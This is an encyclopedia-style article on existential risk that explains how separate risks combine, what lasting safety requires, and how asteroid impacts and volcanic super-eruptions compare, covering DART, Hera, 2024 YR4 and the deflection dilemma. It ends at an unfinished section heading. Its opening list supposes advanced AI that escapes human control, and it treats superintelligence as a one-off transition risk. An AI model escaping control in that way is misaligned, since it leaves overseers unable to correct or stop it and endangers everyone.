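# Priorities among existential risks, and whether humanity can be made safe from all of them

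## What existential risk is, and how averting one danger differs from being safe

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its future potential. The usual candidates are a large asteroid or comet impact, a very large volcanic eruption, nuclear war, a pandemic started with an engineered pathogen, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Philosophers, economists and natural scientists study these dangers both individually and as a combined risk.

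People who want to reduce existential risk can try to remove a particular danger, for instance by finding an asteroid on a collision course and pushing it aside. They can also aim for comprehensive safety, a condition in which the combined risk from all dangers is very low and stays low. A world that has dealt with asteroids may have made almost no progress towards comprehensive safety.

People worried about single dangers long before anyone studied existential risk as a whole. Beard and Torres (2024) recount in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* that Lord Byron reportedly mused with friends about hurling mountains at an approaching comet. Scientists began to take the possibility of worldwide catastrophe seriously only after the Second World War, mainly because of nuclear weapons. The field that studies existential risk as a whole is about two decades old. In an interview with Andy Fitch,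 the philosopher Toby Ord credited John Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996) with the first serious attempt to work out how the risks of extinction fit together.

### The basic terms

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. He sorts the possible outcomes into four classes. Humanity might go extinct before it reaches technological maturity (roughly, the most advanced technology that could feasibly exist), or survive but never reach it. It might also reach maturity in a form that is irreparably bad, or reach it in a good form but come to ruin later.

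Extinction risk is the part of existential risk in which every human dies, for example in an asteroid strike. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives examples of the rest: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. She explains that extinction must be "premature" to count because the heat death of the universe makes it inevitable eventually, and a humanity that lasted as long as physics allows would have suffered no catastrophe that matters to a decision. Permanence is harder to establish. People who had just lived through a totalitarian takeover could not be sure that it would last, which is one reason Greaves leans towards defining existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, judged on the evidence, rather than by the eventual outcome.

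A global catastrophe does severe harm worldwide, but humanity may recover from it. The influenza pandemic of 1918 is an example, and Bostrom points out that it and the two world wars appear as faint dips at most on a graph of world population. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit, unlike most people, saw a larger difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because only killing everyone also prevents all later generations from existing. Whether a catastrophe is global or existential depends on whether humanity recovers, so the same war could be either.

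Natural risk comes from processes that humans do not cause, such as impacts and eruptions. Technological risk, often called anthropogenic risk, comes from human activity, such as engineering a pathogen. Humanity has survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years, which Bostrom takes as a reason to think that none of them is likely to destroy humanity in the next hundred. There is no such record of surviving technologies that do not exist yet.

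The last distinction is between state risks and transition risks. A state risk recurs for as long as humanity stays in a given condition, while a transition risk (or "step risk") arises once, in passing from one condition or technology to another. The standard example of a state risk is an asteroid impact. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. The standard example of a transition risk is the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), total existential risk jumps when such a system appears and then probably stops rising, because either the catastrophe has happened or the AI can prevent all the others. Delaying superintelligence postpones that jump while state risks accumulate.

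The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *State vs. step risk* concludes that there is always reason to reduce state risks early, but no general presumption for or against postponing a transition. It then infers, too quickly, that most existential risk must lie in transitions, reasoning that natural risks tend to be state risks, technological risks tend to be transition risks, and technological risks make up a much larger share. But a technology can bring both kinds of risk, as nuclear weapons did. Bostrom recounts that before the first atomic test in 1945, Robert Oppenheimer ordered a study of whether a detonation might start a self-propagating reaction in the atmosphere. That was a transition risk, and it passed within moments. The arsenals that followed are a state risk, and each year of keeping them adds to the total.

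### What a good actor could do

Protection against existential risk is an extreme kind of public good. Whoever supplies it protects everyone, including people not yet born, but receives only a sliver of the benefit, so Bostrom expects markets and self-interested states to supply too little. To see which dangers would remain without this obstacle, we can imagine a good actor: a state, institution or AI system that means well and has the power to protect everyone. We can then separate dangers that persist only because nobody has yet bothered or paid to end them from dangers that, by their nature, even a good actor could not end.

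In Bostrom's examples, the amount of cooperation needed to avert a danger varies widely. Any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole planet without anyone else's agreement. Giving up a dangerous line of research may require every state to take part, since a single defector could undo the benefit. Some future dangers might even require each state to watch every significant group or individual on its territory.

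### How separate risks combine

Suppose that humanity faces three dangers in a century, with probabilities r₁, r₂ and r₃, and that they are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one would tell nothing about the others. To survive the century humanity must escape all three. The chance of escaping the first is 1 − r₁, and so on, and for independent events the chances multiply. The risk that at least one danger strikes is what remains:

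total = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)

If three dangers have invented risks of 10%, 3% and 0.01% per century, the chance of escaping all three in a century is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.9999, or 87.3%, so the total risk is 12.7%. Adding the three risks gives a slightly higher figure, 13.01%, because it double-counts centuries in which two dangers would both have struck. The table shows the effect of removing one or two of the dangers, assuming the remaining risks stay the same from century to century.

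| Danger removed | Total risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.71% | 26% | about 1 in 800,000 |
| The 0.01% danger | 12.70% | 26% | about 1 in 790,000 |
| The 3% danger | 10.01% | 35% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| The 10% danger | 3.01% | 74% | 5% |
| The 10% and 3% dangers | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% |

Completely removing the smallest danger has almost no effect on humanity's chance of survival. Removing the largest makes survival over a hundred centuries nearly 40,000 times as likely, but the chance is still only about 5%, because the 3% danger recurs every century. Economists and philosophers call the risk that remains from all the other dangers the background risk, and over long periods it determines whether humanity survives.

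Real dangers are not independent. Ord told Fitch that war between great powers raises several risks at once, and guessed that ruling it out might remove a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. In the example, links between the three dangers have a limited effect on the total, which must lie between the largest single risk, 10%, and the sum of all three, 13.01%. Links matter more for policy, because removing a common cause lowers several risks at once.

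The figures are a bigger worry, especially the small ones. Bostrom's probabilities are the degrees of belief a reasonable observer would hold on the evidence, so they have to allow for the chance that the analysis behind them is wrong. Suppose scientists put a danger at 0.01%, but there is a 1% chance that their work is seriously flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were. The overall risk is then about 0.06%, six times their estimate, and most of it comes from the possible flaw. Better research can therefore lower a risk, in this sense, before anyone has built a defence.

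### The condition for lasting safety

A low total this century is only half of comprehensive safety, because the total also has to stay low. Let R₁ be the total risk in the first century, R₂ in the second, and so on. Each is a hazard rate: the probability of catastrophe in that period, provided that none has happened before. The chance of surviving them all is the product (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)(1 − R₃)…, continued without end. It is above zero only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite sum. (If they do, it is above zero, so long as no single century is certain to be fatal.)

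We can see why by taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. For a small risk, the logarithm of 1 − R is nearly −R. If the R's have a finite sum, the logarithm of the survival chance is also finite, so the chance is positive. If their sum grows without limit, the logarithm falls without limit and the chance goes to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the same condition in continuous time. They call the area under the hazard rate curve the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of survival is e^(−X). That chance is about 82% if X is 0.2 and zero if X is infinite.

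If the risk per century stays constant, however small it is, the chance of survival falls toward zero over time. At 1% per century, it is 37% after a hundred centuries and about 0.004% after a thousand. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each century, the risks for all centuries add up to 20%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 81%. Nearly all of the danger comes early, since the chance of surviving the first three centuries is already down to 83%.

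For humanity to have any chance of surviving for ever, the risk per century has to fall towards zero fast enough. If it is 10% in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum of the risks has no limit and the chance of survival sinks towards zero. It is 59% after a hundred centuries and about 23.5% after a million. If the 10% is instead divided by the square of the century's number, the chance of surviving for ever is 84%. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, likewise find that when risk falls as a power of time, the total is bounded only if the power is greater than one.

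"For ever" is an idealisation. Bostrom notes that nobody can eliminate existential risk completely, since an event in the fabric of space could in principle destroy everything without warning. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural risk out of their model and use "survival" to mean a long, flourishing future that a natural catastrophe eventually ends. Ord likewise uses "existential security", his term for lasting comprehensive safety, to mean a safeguarded future rather than immortality. The condition is still a good test of any plan, because a plan that leaves a constant risk will eventually fail.

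How the sum could become finite depends on the kind of risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk, the hazard rate depends on the level of technology. Halting progress freezes the rate at its present value, which makes a catastrophe eventually certain, even if further progress would have led to safety. With transition risk, only the act of developing new technologies is dangerous, so stopping altogether is the safest path. A world that already has some dangerous technology and could invent more faces both kinds of risk. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the least risk is typically above zero.

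Another route to safety is to have several separate copies of humanity. *Survival Strategies* (2008) distinguishes being many from being smart as ways to last. Sandberg and Armstrong analyse being many for anything that can copy itself in separate places and replace the copies it loses. If each copy has a 10% chance of destruction per century, independently of the others, two copies have a 1% chance of being destroyed in the same century and three have a 0.1% chance. A fixed number of copies still fails in the long run, but the number needs to grow only logarithmically with time, reaching about nine after a million centuries. Self-sustaining settlements in space might serve as copies against a disaster confined to one planet. They would not help against common-mode risks, which strike every copy at once and which Sandberg and Armstrong expect to dominate in practice. If such a risk never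 shrinks towards zero, no number of copies is enough.

### What to ask about each danger

Four questions place a danger between those that someone could simply remove and those that only comprehensive safety would deal with.

1. How large is it? The answer fixes how much its removal can change the total, and it has to include the chance that the estimate is wrong.
2. Could one good actor end it, or would everyone have to cooperate?
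3. Can it return? A danger that anyone with the means can create again drops out of the product for a while and then comes back, so its risk has to stay near zero in every later century as well.
4. Does the remedy bring a danger of its own? Bostrom warns that global coordination strong enough to monitor the entire world population would, without adequate safeguards, create very significant existential risks, such as permanent stagnation under a repressive regime. A remedy of this sort adds a factor to the product. If it removes the 3% danger in the example and introduces a new one of 4%, the total rises from 12.7% to 13.6%.

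## Asteroid and comet impacts

Impacts are the existential risk that a single actor could come closest to eliminating. One space agency could find nearly all the large asteroids near Earth, calculate their paths for the next century and deflect any that were going to hit. Astronomers have found most of the largest ones. Deflection has succeeded in one test, on a small asteroid that posed no threat to Earth.

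Most asteroids orbit the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. The European Space Agency (ESA) defines a near-Earth asteroid as one whose orbit brings it within roughly 45 million km of Earth (*40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!*, 2025). By December 2026 astronomers knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids and 125 near-Earth comets (ESA NEO Coordination Centre, *Newsletter December 2026*, 2026).

### How often impacts happen

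Small bodies hit Earth often and large ones very rarely. Scientists estimate the rates from craters, mainly on the Moon, and from the number of asteroids that telescopes detect today. The figures below could easily be off by a factor of two.

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 50 to 100 years | Injuries and broken windows, as at Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 |
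| 60 m | about 1,000 years | Destruction of a city, if it hits one |
| 140 m | about 20,000 years | Devastation of a region |
| 1 km | about 500,000 years | Global catastrophe |
| 10 km | 100 million years or more | Mass extinction, as 66 million years ago |

Only the last two rows are relevant to existential risk. A 1 km asteroid could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world, though humanity would probably survive. Ord puts the existential risk from impacts at about one in a million over the next hundred years, largely because such large objects are rare.

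Astronomers have concentrated on the large bodies, which are also the easiest to see. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) lists 873 known asteroids larger than 1 km, with about 50 left to find, so surveys have found about 95% of them. It lists 11,343 larger than 140 m, with about 14,000 left to find, so surveys have found about 45% of those. Particle.news' *NASA Warns 15,000 Medium Near-Earth Asteroids Remain Untracked* gives NASA's 2026 tally as 876 larger than 1 km and 11,493 larger than 140 m. NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, told a scientific meeting in February 2026 that the agency had located only about 40% of some 25,000 asteroids larger than 140 m (The Washington Times, 2026). The 2026 tally is 46% of that total, so her figure looks like a cautious rounding.

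The share is rising slowly. NASA's inspector general put it at 24% in 2014. Discoveries in 2026 were running a few hundred behind the previous year's, according to ESA's NEO Coordination Centre. NASA plans a 2027 launch for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that can detect dark asteroids.

This work takes very few people. NASA OIG found that after NASA's first planetary defence officer retired, the coordinating office had one full-time federal employee and fewer than ten others who gave it part of their time, not counting the telescopes and survey teams. The work requires no treaty, and nobody has to give anything up.

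### How a catalogue lowers the risk

Finding asteroids can greatly lower the risk of an impact without changing their orbits, because the risk depends on what people know. If 1 km asteroids hit Earth once in 500,000 years on average, someone who knew nothing else would put the chance of such an impact in the next century at 1 in 5,000. If astronomers then found 95% of these asteroids and calculated that none of them would hit within a century, any impact would have to come from the remaining 5%, and the chance would fall to about 1 in 100,000. If one of the known asteroids were on course to hit Earth, people would have decades of warning.

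The calculation assumes that the undiscovered 5% of asteroids are as likely to hit Earth as the others. That may be slightly wrong, because unusual orbits can keep asteroids from being noticed. Predictions also get worse with time, because each close pass by a planet magnifies small errors in an orbit. A catalogue that is good for a century therefore needs upkeep. Without it, the danger would in this sense return, but slowly, and no new invention could make it return faster.

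Keeping track of asteroids depends on a few instruments. Radar measures an asteroid's distance to within a few metres and its speed towards or away from Earth to within millimetres per second, according to the *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) of ESA's NEO Coordination Centre. In March 2021 radar observations ruled out the last possible impacts of Apophis, an asteroid that had worried astronomers since 2004, and cut the uncertainty in its position at its 2029 flyby from hundreds of kilometres to a few. The Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which had observed 802 near-Earth asteroids by radar, stopped working in 2020. The large Goldstone antenna in California, which had observed 488, was under maintenance in November 2026.

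### The case of 2024 YR4

In late December 2024 a survey telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate passed 1% in late January 2025 and reached 3.1% on 18 February. It fell to about 0.3% two days later and was close to zero within a week. The *Newsletter January 2026* of ESA's NEO Coordination Centre (2026) describes 2024 YR4 as the first such case since Apophis, two decades earlier.

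We should expect this rise and sudden fall in the estimated chance of impact for an asteroid that is going to miss. Early observations determine an orbit only roughly, so astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a very long line. If every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of impact is Earth's diameter, about 12,700 km, divided by the length of the line. With a line 1.3 million km long, the chance is 1%. Further observations shorten the line. If it shrinks to 410,000 km and still includes Earth, the chance rises to 3.1%, even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost zero.

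If astronomers' estimates are sound, about 97 in 100 asteroids that reach a 3% impact probability will later see it fall to zero, and the other three will hit Earth. A rising probability is therefore no sign that it will keep rising, though people who saw the figure triple in three weeks could easily take it for a trend.

The alarm led astronomers to measure the asteroid sooner than they otherwise would have. Astronomy (2025) reports that images from the James Webb Space Telescope showed it to be about 60 m across, large enough to destroy a city but not to threaten humanity. It still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until more Webb observations in February 2026 ruled that out too.

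### DART and Hera

If the asteroid had turned out to be on course to hit Earth, someone would have had to deflect it. NASA had tried this on 26 September 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a body 151 m wide that orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. According to ETV Bharat's *First Look Revealed* (2026), the spacecraft weighed 580 kg and hit at about 6.1 km/s.

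Before the impact, Dimorphos took about 11 hours 55 minutes to orbit Didymos. The impact slowed it by 2.7 mm/s (Lea, 2026, *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system*), which moved it into a smaller orbit that took 33 minutes less. NASA had counted any change above 73 seconds as a success.

Most of the push that DART gave Dimorphos came from debris. When rock flies off the surface back towards where the spacecraft came from, the asteroid recoils in the other direction, as a gun does when fired. The momentum enhancement factor, β, is the asteroid's total change in momentum divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. It is 1 if no debris escapes. *Momentum transfer from the DART mission kinetic impact on asteroid Dimorphos* (Cheng et al., 2023) estimates β at about 3.6, which means the debris contributed more than twice as much momentum as the spacecraft.

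That figure assumes a mass for the asteroid, which nobody had measured. If Dimorphos is lighter than Cheng and colleagues assumed, the same change in speed took less momentum and β is smaller. They give a range for β of 2.2 to 4.9. A planner who did not know β for another asteroid could be wrong by a factor of two or more about how far an impact would move it.

ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the asteroids in autumn 2026 to find out what had happened. The first detailed images, released on 25 November, surprised the scientists by showing a crater. Simulations reported in ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid* (2024) had suggested that the whole body changed shape and that probably no crater remained. The crater is the size of a stadium, according to ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026), and ESA's *Hera’s asteroid shows its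 crater face* (2026) describes an entire side of Dimorphos turned into a flattened crater. The boulder fields elsewhere look just as they did before the impact.

Dimorphos is also tumbling, according to ESA's mission scientist, Michael Kueppers, in IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026). Sabina Raducan, who had worked on the simulations, said in KSL's *New images reveal stadium-size crater left by humanity's first planetary defense test* (2026) that Dimorphos used to keep one face towards Didymos, as the Moon does towards Earth, and compared its present motion to that of a barrel thrown down the stairs. Hundreds of boulders surround the pair, and the team does not yet know whether DART knocked them loose.

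Debris can also push an asteroid in unintended directions. *Hera observes asteroids as DART reveals more about its destination* (Luinstra, 2025) describes a study of images from a small companion craft that flew past minutes after DART's impact. Tony Farnham and colleagues tracked 104 boulders leaving at up to 52 m/s. About 70% were in one cluster, probably fragments of a boulder that one of DART's solar panels had struck. Because they flew off sideways, they probably tilted the asteroid's orbit slightly. *Four years ago, NASA punched an asteroid* (Bartels, 2026) reports that the orbital period was still changing six months after the impact, for unclear reasons.

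Hera's team plans to measure the mass of Dimorphos, which would narrow the range for β. The result will still apply to only one loosely bound pile of rubble, and a solid asteroid might shed much less debris when hit.

### How far a push moves an asteroid

A small push is enough if it comes early. Suppose that a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed along its path by Δv, a time t before the predicted impact. By the date of the impact, the asteroid's displacement along its orbit is roughly

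displacement ≈ 3 × Δv × t

The factor of 3 comes from the change in the asteroid's orbit, and would be absent if the asteroid moved in a straight line. For a nearly circular orbit, raising the speed by 1% makes the orbit 2% wider. By Kepler's third law, the period then grows by one and a half times that percentage, or 3%, so the asteroid arrives later on every lap and the delays add up.

DART provides a check on this. ESA's *First light* puts the orbital speed of Dimorphos at about 18 cm/s, so a change of 2.7 mm/s is 1.5%. The orbital period should change by three times that percentage, and 4.5% of 11 hours 55 minutes is 32 minutes, compared with a measured change of 33 minutes.

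A push of 1 cm/s ten years (about 316 million seconds) before an impact would move the asteroid 3 × 0.01 × 316,000,000 metres, or about 9,500 km. Earth's radius is 6,371 km, so this would turn a direct hit into a miss, though a real mission would need some margin because Earth's gravity pulls in bodies that would otherwise just miss. With only one year's warning, the same push would move the asteroid less than 1,000 km.

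DART's push was about a quarter of that. The table shows what one impact like DART's would do to asteroids of other sizes, assuming the same density and β. Mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so the effect shrinks very quickly as diameter increases.

| Diameter | Change in speed from one DART-sized impact | Displacement after 10 years | Impacts needed to move it one Earth radius |
|---|---|---|---|
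| 151 m | 2.7 mm/s | 2,600 km | 3 |
| 300 m | 0.34 mm/s | 330 km | 20 |
| 1 km | 0.009 mm/s | 9 km | about 720 |
| 10 km | 0.000009 mm/s | 9 m | about 720,000 |

Even for a body the size of Dimorphos, a single DART spacecraft would have to hit about 25 years before the body was due to strike Earth. A 1 km asteroid would require far bigger spacecraft. A ten-tonne spacecraft hitting at 10 km/s would have 28 times DART's momentum, and 26 of them would deflect the asteroid enough in ten years to miss Earth. A rich state could manage that, at great expense. Spacecraft impacts could not deflect a 10 km asteroid on any timescale that matters here.

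DART therefore demonstrated a defence against asteroids that could destroy cities and regions. However, The Washington Times reports that humanity currently cannot deflect an asteroid, because nobody keeps a second DART ready to launch.

### Large bodies and late warnings

A nuclear explosion some distance from the surface is the main candidate for deflecting a body that could threaten humanity. The bomb's X-rays would vaporise a thin layer of the surface, and the escaping vapour would push the rest in the opposite direction. The US National Research Council concluded in *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) that this was the only practical way to move asteroids larger than about 1 km, apart from a fleet of a hundred or more heavy spacecraft.

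Nobody has tried using X-rays from a nuclear explosion to deflect an asteroid in space. Moore and colleagues (2024) tested the principle at Sandia National Laboratories by firing X-ray pulses at pieces of quartz and silica about a centimetre wide. Vapour from the surface pushed the targets away at about 70 m/s. They scaled up the result and estimated that the method could deflect asteroids about 4 km across. That is a very large extrapolation, and real asteroids are rougher and more loosely packed than a piece of quartz.

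A state is also less able to deal with the danger alone if deflection requires nuclear explosives. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids its parties to set off nuclear explosions in space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to station nuclear weapons there. A state with rockets and warheads could still act alone in an emergency, and few would complain if an impact were certain. But rehearsing the deflection beforehand would be much harder, and a method that nobody has rehearsed may fail.

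Long-period comets are the hardest case. They take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, often many thousands, and spend nearly all of that time too far away to be seen, so no survey of near-Earth space can list them in advance. Robert McNaught discovered comet Siding Spring in January 2013, and in October 2014 it passed about 140,000 km from Mars, roughly a third of the distance between Earth and the Moon. If it had been heading for Earth, people would have had less than two years to build, launch and deliver a defence.

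With so little time, the factor of 3 also drops out of the formula because the comet does not complete another orbit, leaving a displacement of only about Δv × t. Moving a comet by Earth's radius in one year requires changing its velocity by 20 cm/s, twenty times the change in the asteroid example, and the comet may be several kilometres wide. A nuclear explosion might be strong enough, but only if the spacecraft to deliver it already existed.

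Comets cause a small share of all impacts but a larger share of those involving the biggest bodies. Finding every asteroid would leave the risk from comets unchanged.

### The deflection dilemma

Technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro (1994) raised this problem, now known as the deflection dilemma, in *Dangers of asteroid deflection*. They argued that large natural impacts are so rare that misuse of a deflection system could easily be the greater danger. They supported surveys but thought it premature to build the means of moving asteroids. Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice* (2020). He considers it extremely unlikely that people would cause an asteroid impact, whether in a war or by accident while mining an asteroid, but thinks this may still be a bigger risk than a natural impact.

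The dilemma gets worse the farther the system can move an asteroid. Suppose it can move a large one by 9,500 km, as in the example. It can then save Earth from any asteroid that would hit, but it can also turn an asteroid into a weapon if the asteroid would otherwise pass within 9,500 km of the surface. Ignoring Earth's gravity, the number of asteroids that pass within a given distance of Earth's centre grows with the square of that distance, so for every asteroid that would hit, about five would pass close enough for misuse. The system would do more harm than good only if someone used it as a weapon on more than one in five of those passes, which is hard to believe. But if the system could move asteroids by ten Earth radii, there would be 120 such passes for every natural impact, and misuse on one in 120 would cancel the benefit.

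A deflection system just strong enough for defence is of very little use to an attacker. The asteroid 2001 WN5, which is nearly 1 km wide, will pass about 250,000 km from Earth in June 2028, unusually close for its size. Turning a pass like that into a hit would require changing the asteroid's velocity by about 25 cm/s ten years in advance, equivalent to some 27,000 impacts by NASA's DART spacecraft.

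This argument is weaker for asteroids that pass close to Earth, because Earth's gravity can supply much of the deflection an attacker needs. If an asteroid passes through one of several small regions of space, called keyholes, Earth's gravity bends its path so that it hits Earth years later. Astronomers once calculated that a keyhole for the 2029 flyby of Apophis was only about 600 m wide. Pushing an asteroid into a keyhole can take far less force than pushing it straight at Earth, but it takes far more precision, and DART's results show how imprecise deflection by impact can be. A slower method would suit an attacker better, such as a heavy spacecraft that hovers beside the asteroid for years and tows it by gravity.

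An asteroid would also make a poor weapon for most purposes. It would take years or decades to arrive, whereas a state with nuclear warheads can already destroy a city within the hour. Anyone with a telescope could track it on the way. Radar that measures speeds to within millimetres per second would easily detect a change of 1 cm/s, if a working antenna happened to be pointed at the asteroid. Other states could then push it back, but only if they too could deflect asteroids.

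None of this would deter someone who wanted to kill everyone and was willing to wait. They would need to control a space programme for years without being stopped, though, and would probably find an engineered pathogen cheaper. Cost is a weaker safeguard against the misuse of nuclear deflection, because one or a few warheads can replace hundreds of spacecraft, and several states already have warheads. It is therefore most important to control the systems that could protect humanity from the largest asteroids and comets.

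International control is limited so far. The International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, both formed on the recommendation of a United Nations committee, share observations and plan possible missions. Their role is advisory, and they cannot order or forbid a launch.

Even honest use of deflection would need some agreement between countries. Russell Schweickart, a former astronaut, pointed out in *The Real Deflection Dilemma* (2004) that deflecting an asteroid moves its predicted point of impact across Earth's surface and then off the planet. If the mission fails halfway, the asteroid hits a country that was never in danger. A state acting alone to save its own cities could therefore endanger another country's. This matters less for an asteroid large enough to threaten everyone, since every country would be in danger wherever it hit.

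Sagan and Ostro's advice to survey first and build defences later still looks right for asteroids. A survey gives nobody a weapon, and finding a large asteroid early would probably leave decades to build a defence. Waiting adds much risk only for small asteroids found late and for long-period comets. A defence against comets would have to be constantly ready, with nuclear explosives and the power to move very large bodies, which is the kind of system Sagan and Ostro feared most.

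## Volcanic eruptions, and how natural risk compares with technological risk

No state can stop a volcano from erupting. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk from very large eruptions at about 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years, a hundred times his figure for asteroid and comet impacts. Eruptions make up nearly all of the natural risk he counts, so a comparison of natural with technological risk depends mostly on them.

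Volcanologists rank eruptions by the mass of material they throw out, and each step up the magnitude scale means ten times as much. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia reached magnitude 7, throwing out roughly 100 billion tonnes. A super-eruption has a magnitude of at least 8, which means at least a trillion tonnes.

### How an eruption cools the planet

Ash and hot gas kill people near the volcano, but the worldwide danger comes from sulphur. An eruption releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid. Rain washes the droplets out of the lower atmosphere within weeks. A powerful eruption can send the gas into the stratosphere, above the rain, where the droplets spread around the world and reflect sunlight for several years. *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism* (Lin, Svensson and colleagues, 2022) describes a cooling of several degrees,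 in one hemisphere or worldwide. After Tambora the global average fell by about one degree, according to the University of Cambridge. Crops failed on a huge scale, and famine, uprisings and epidemics followed.

Cooling increases less than proportionally with the amount of sulphur, because droplets in a dense cloud merge, and larger droplets reflect less light for their weight and fall sooner. Lin and colleagues used three methods to estimate, from the acid in old ice, how much sunlight past eruptions blocked. The newest method, which allows for rapid changes in the droplets, gave a total little more than a third of the oldest method's. Even if we knew how much sulphur a super-eruption would release, we could not say with much confidence how cold it would get.

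### How often large eruptions happen

Some of the acid falls on Greenland and Antarctica, where each year's snow buries the last. Scientists drill ice cores there and look for layers with unusually high sulphate. Lin and colleagues compared six cores covering the period from 60,000 to 9,000 years ago and found 85 eruptions that left acid at both poles. They estimate that 69 of these released more sulphur than Tambora. They could not match the cores from the two poles for part of the period, so the count covers about 43,000 years, which gives an average of one such eruption every 625 years.

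Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, counted 75 layers in a single Antarctic ice core that were acidic enough to suggest an eruption of magnitude 7 or more. That is about one every 2,700 years, and the rate hardly changed over the 200,000 years.

Geologists can also count the deposits that eruptions left on land. Erosion and later eruptions have removed or buried many of the older ones, so a simple count is too low. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) allows for the missing deposits and estimates one super-eruption every 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years.

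| Type of eruption | Evidence | Average interval | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 7 | Simple count of deposits | 3,300 years | 3% |
| Magnitude 7 or more | One Antarctic core (Wolff and colleagues) | 2,700 years | 4% |
| Larger effect on climate than Tambora | Cores from both poles (Lin and colleagues) | 625 years | 15% |
| Magnitude 8 | Simple count of deposits | 100,000 years | 0.1% |
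| Magnitude 8 or more | Corrected count (Rougier and colleagues) | 17,000 years | 0.6% |
| Effect on climate at least as large as that of Oruanui, a super-eruption in New Zealand | Cores from both poles (Lin and colleagues) | 14,000 years | 0.7% |

The two best estimates for super-eruptions agree well, given that one comes from rock and the other from ice cores. But the ice-core estimate is based on only three eruptions.

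Estimates for magnitude 7 eruptions differ by a factor of four or five, partly because they are based on different measures. Lin and colleagues rank eruptions by their effect on sunlight, and some volcanoes release far more sulphur than others of the same size. Wolff and colleagues infer magnitude from acid deposits, using a few known tropical eruptions as a reference. They probably miss some eruptions in the far north, which leave less acid in Antarctica.

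The volcanologist Mike Cassidy and the global risk researcher Lara Mani drew attention to the higher figure in a 2022 article in *Nature*. The University of Cambridge quotes Mani as saying there is a 1 in 6 chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years. But that figure comes from the 625-year interval, so it is the chance of an eruption that affects the climate more than Tambora did. The chance of an eruption of Tambora's size may be nearer 1 in 25. For harvests, an eruption's effect on sunlight matters more than its size.

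### What Toba did to humans

About 74,000 years ago, Toba, a volcano on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, produced the largest eruption of the past two million years. Human genes contain signs that our ancestors were once very few. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that the eruption had reduced their numbers, and for a while many people believed that it had almost wiped out humanity.

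Later evidence, reviewed in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), has mostly gone against this. Sediment from Lake Malawi in East Africa shows no severe volcanic winter at the time. Archaeologists found that people in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption. Most great ape populations did not collapse, though those of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may have. But some of the climate records average conditions over decades, so they could miss a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery.

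ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, conclude that the Toba eruption probably did not bring humans close to extinction. They add that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could. Estimates of how often Toba-sized eruptions happen range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million years.

Toba is an imperfect guide to what would happen today. The people who lived through it were hunter-gatherers in small groups. About eight billion people now depend on farming and trade, and several bad harvests in a row could kill a large share of them. But people now live on every continent and have stored food, fishing fleets and heated greenhouses, so an eruption would be less likely to kill everyone. The existential risk may lie mainly in a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. We cannot judge from Toba how likely that is, because civilisation did not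 yet exist.

Dividing Ord's estimate into two parts shows how much it depends on this question. If a super-eruption happens every 17,000 years on average, the chance of one in the next century is about 1 in 170. For the existential risk to be 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 60 super-eruptions would have to destroy humanity's prospects. The 1 in 170 is based on evidence from rock and ice, but the 1 in 60 is a judgement.

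### What monitoring can achieve

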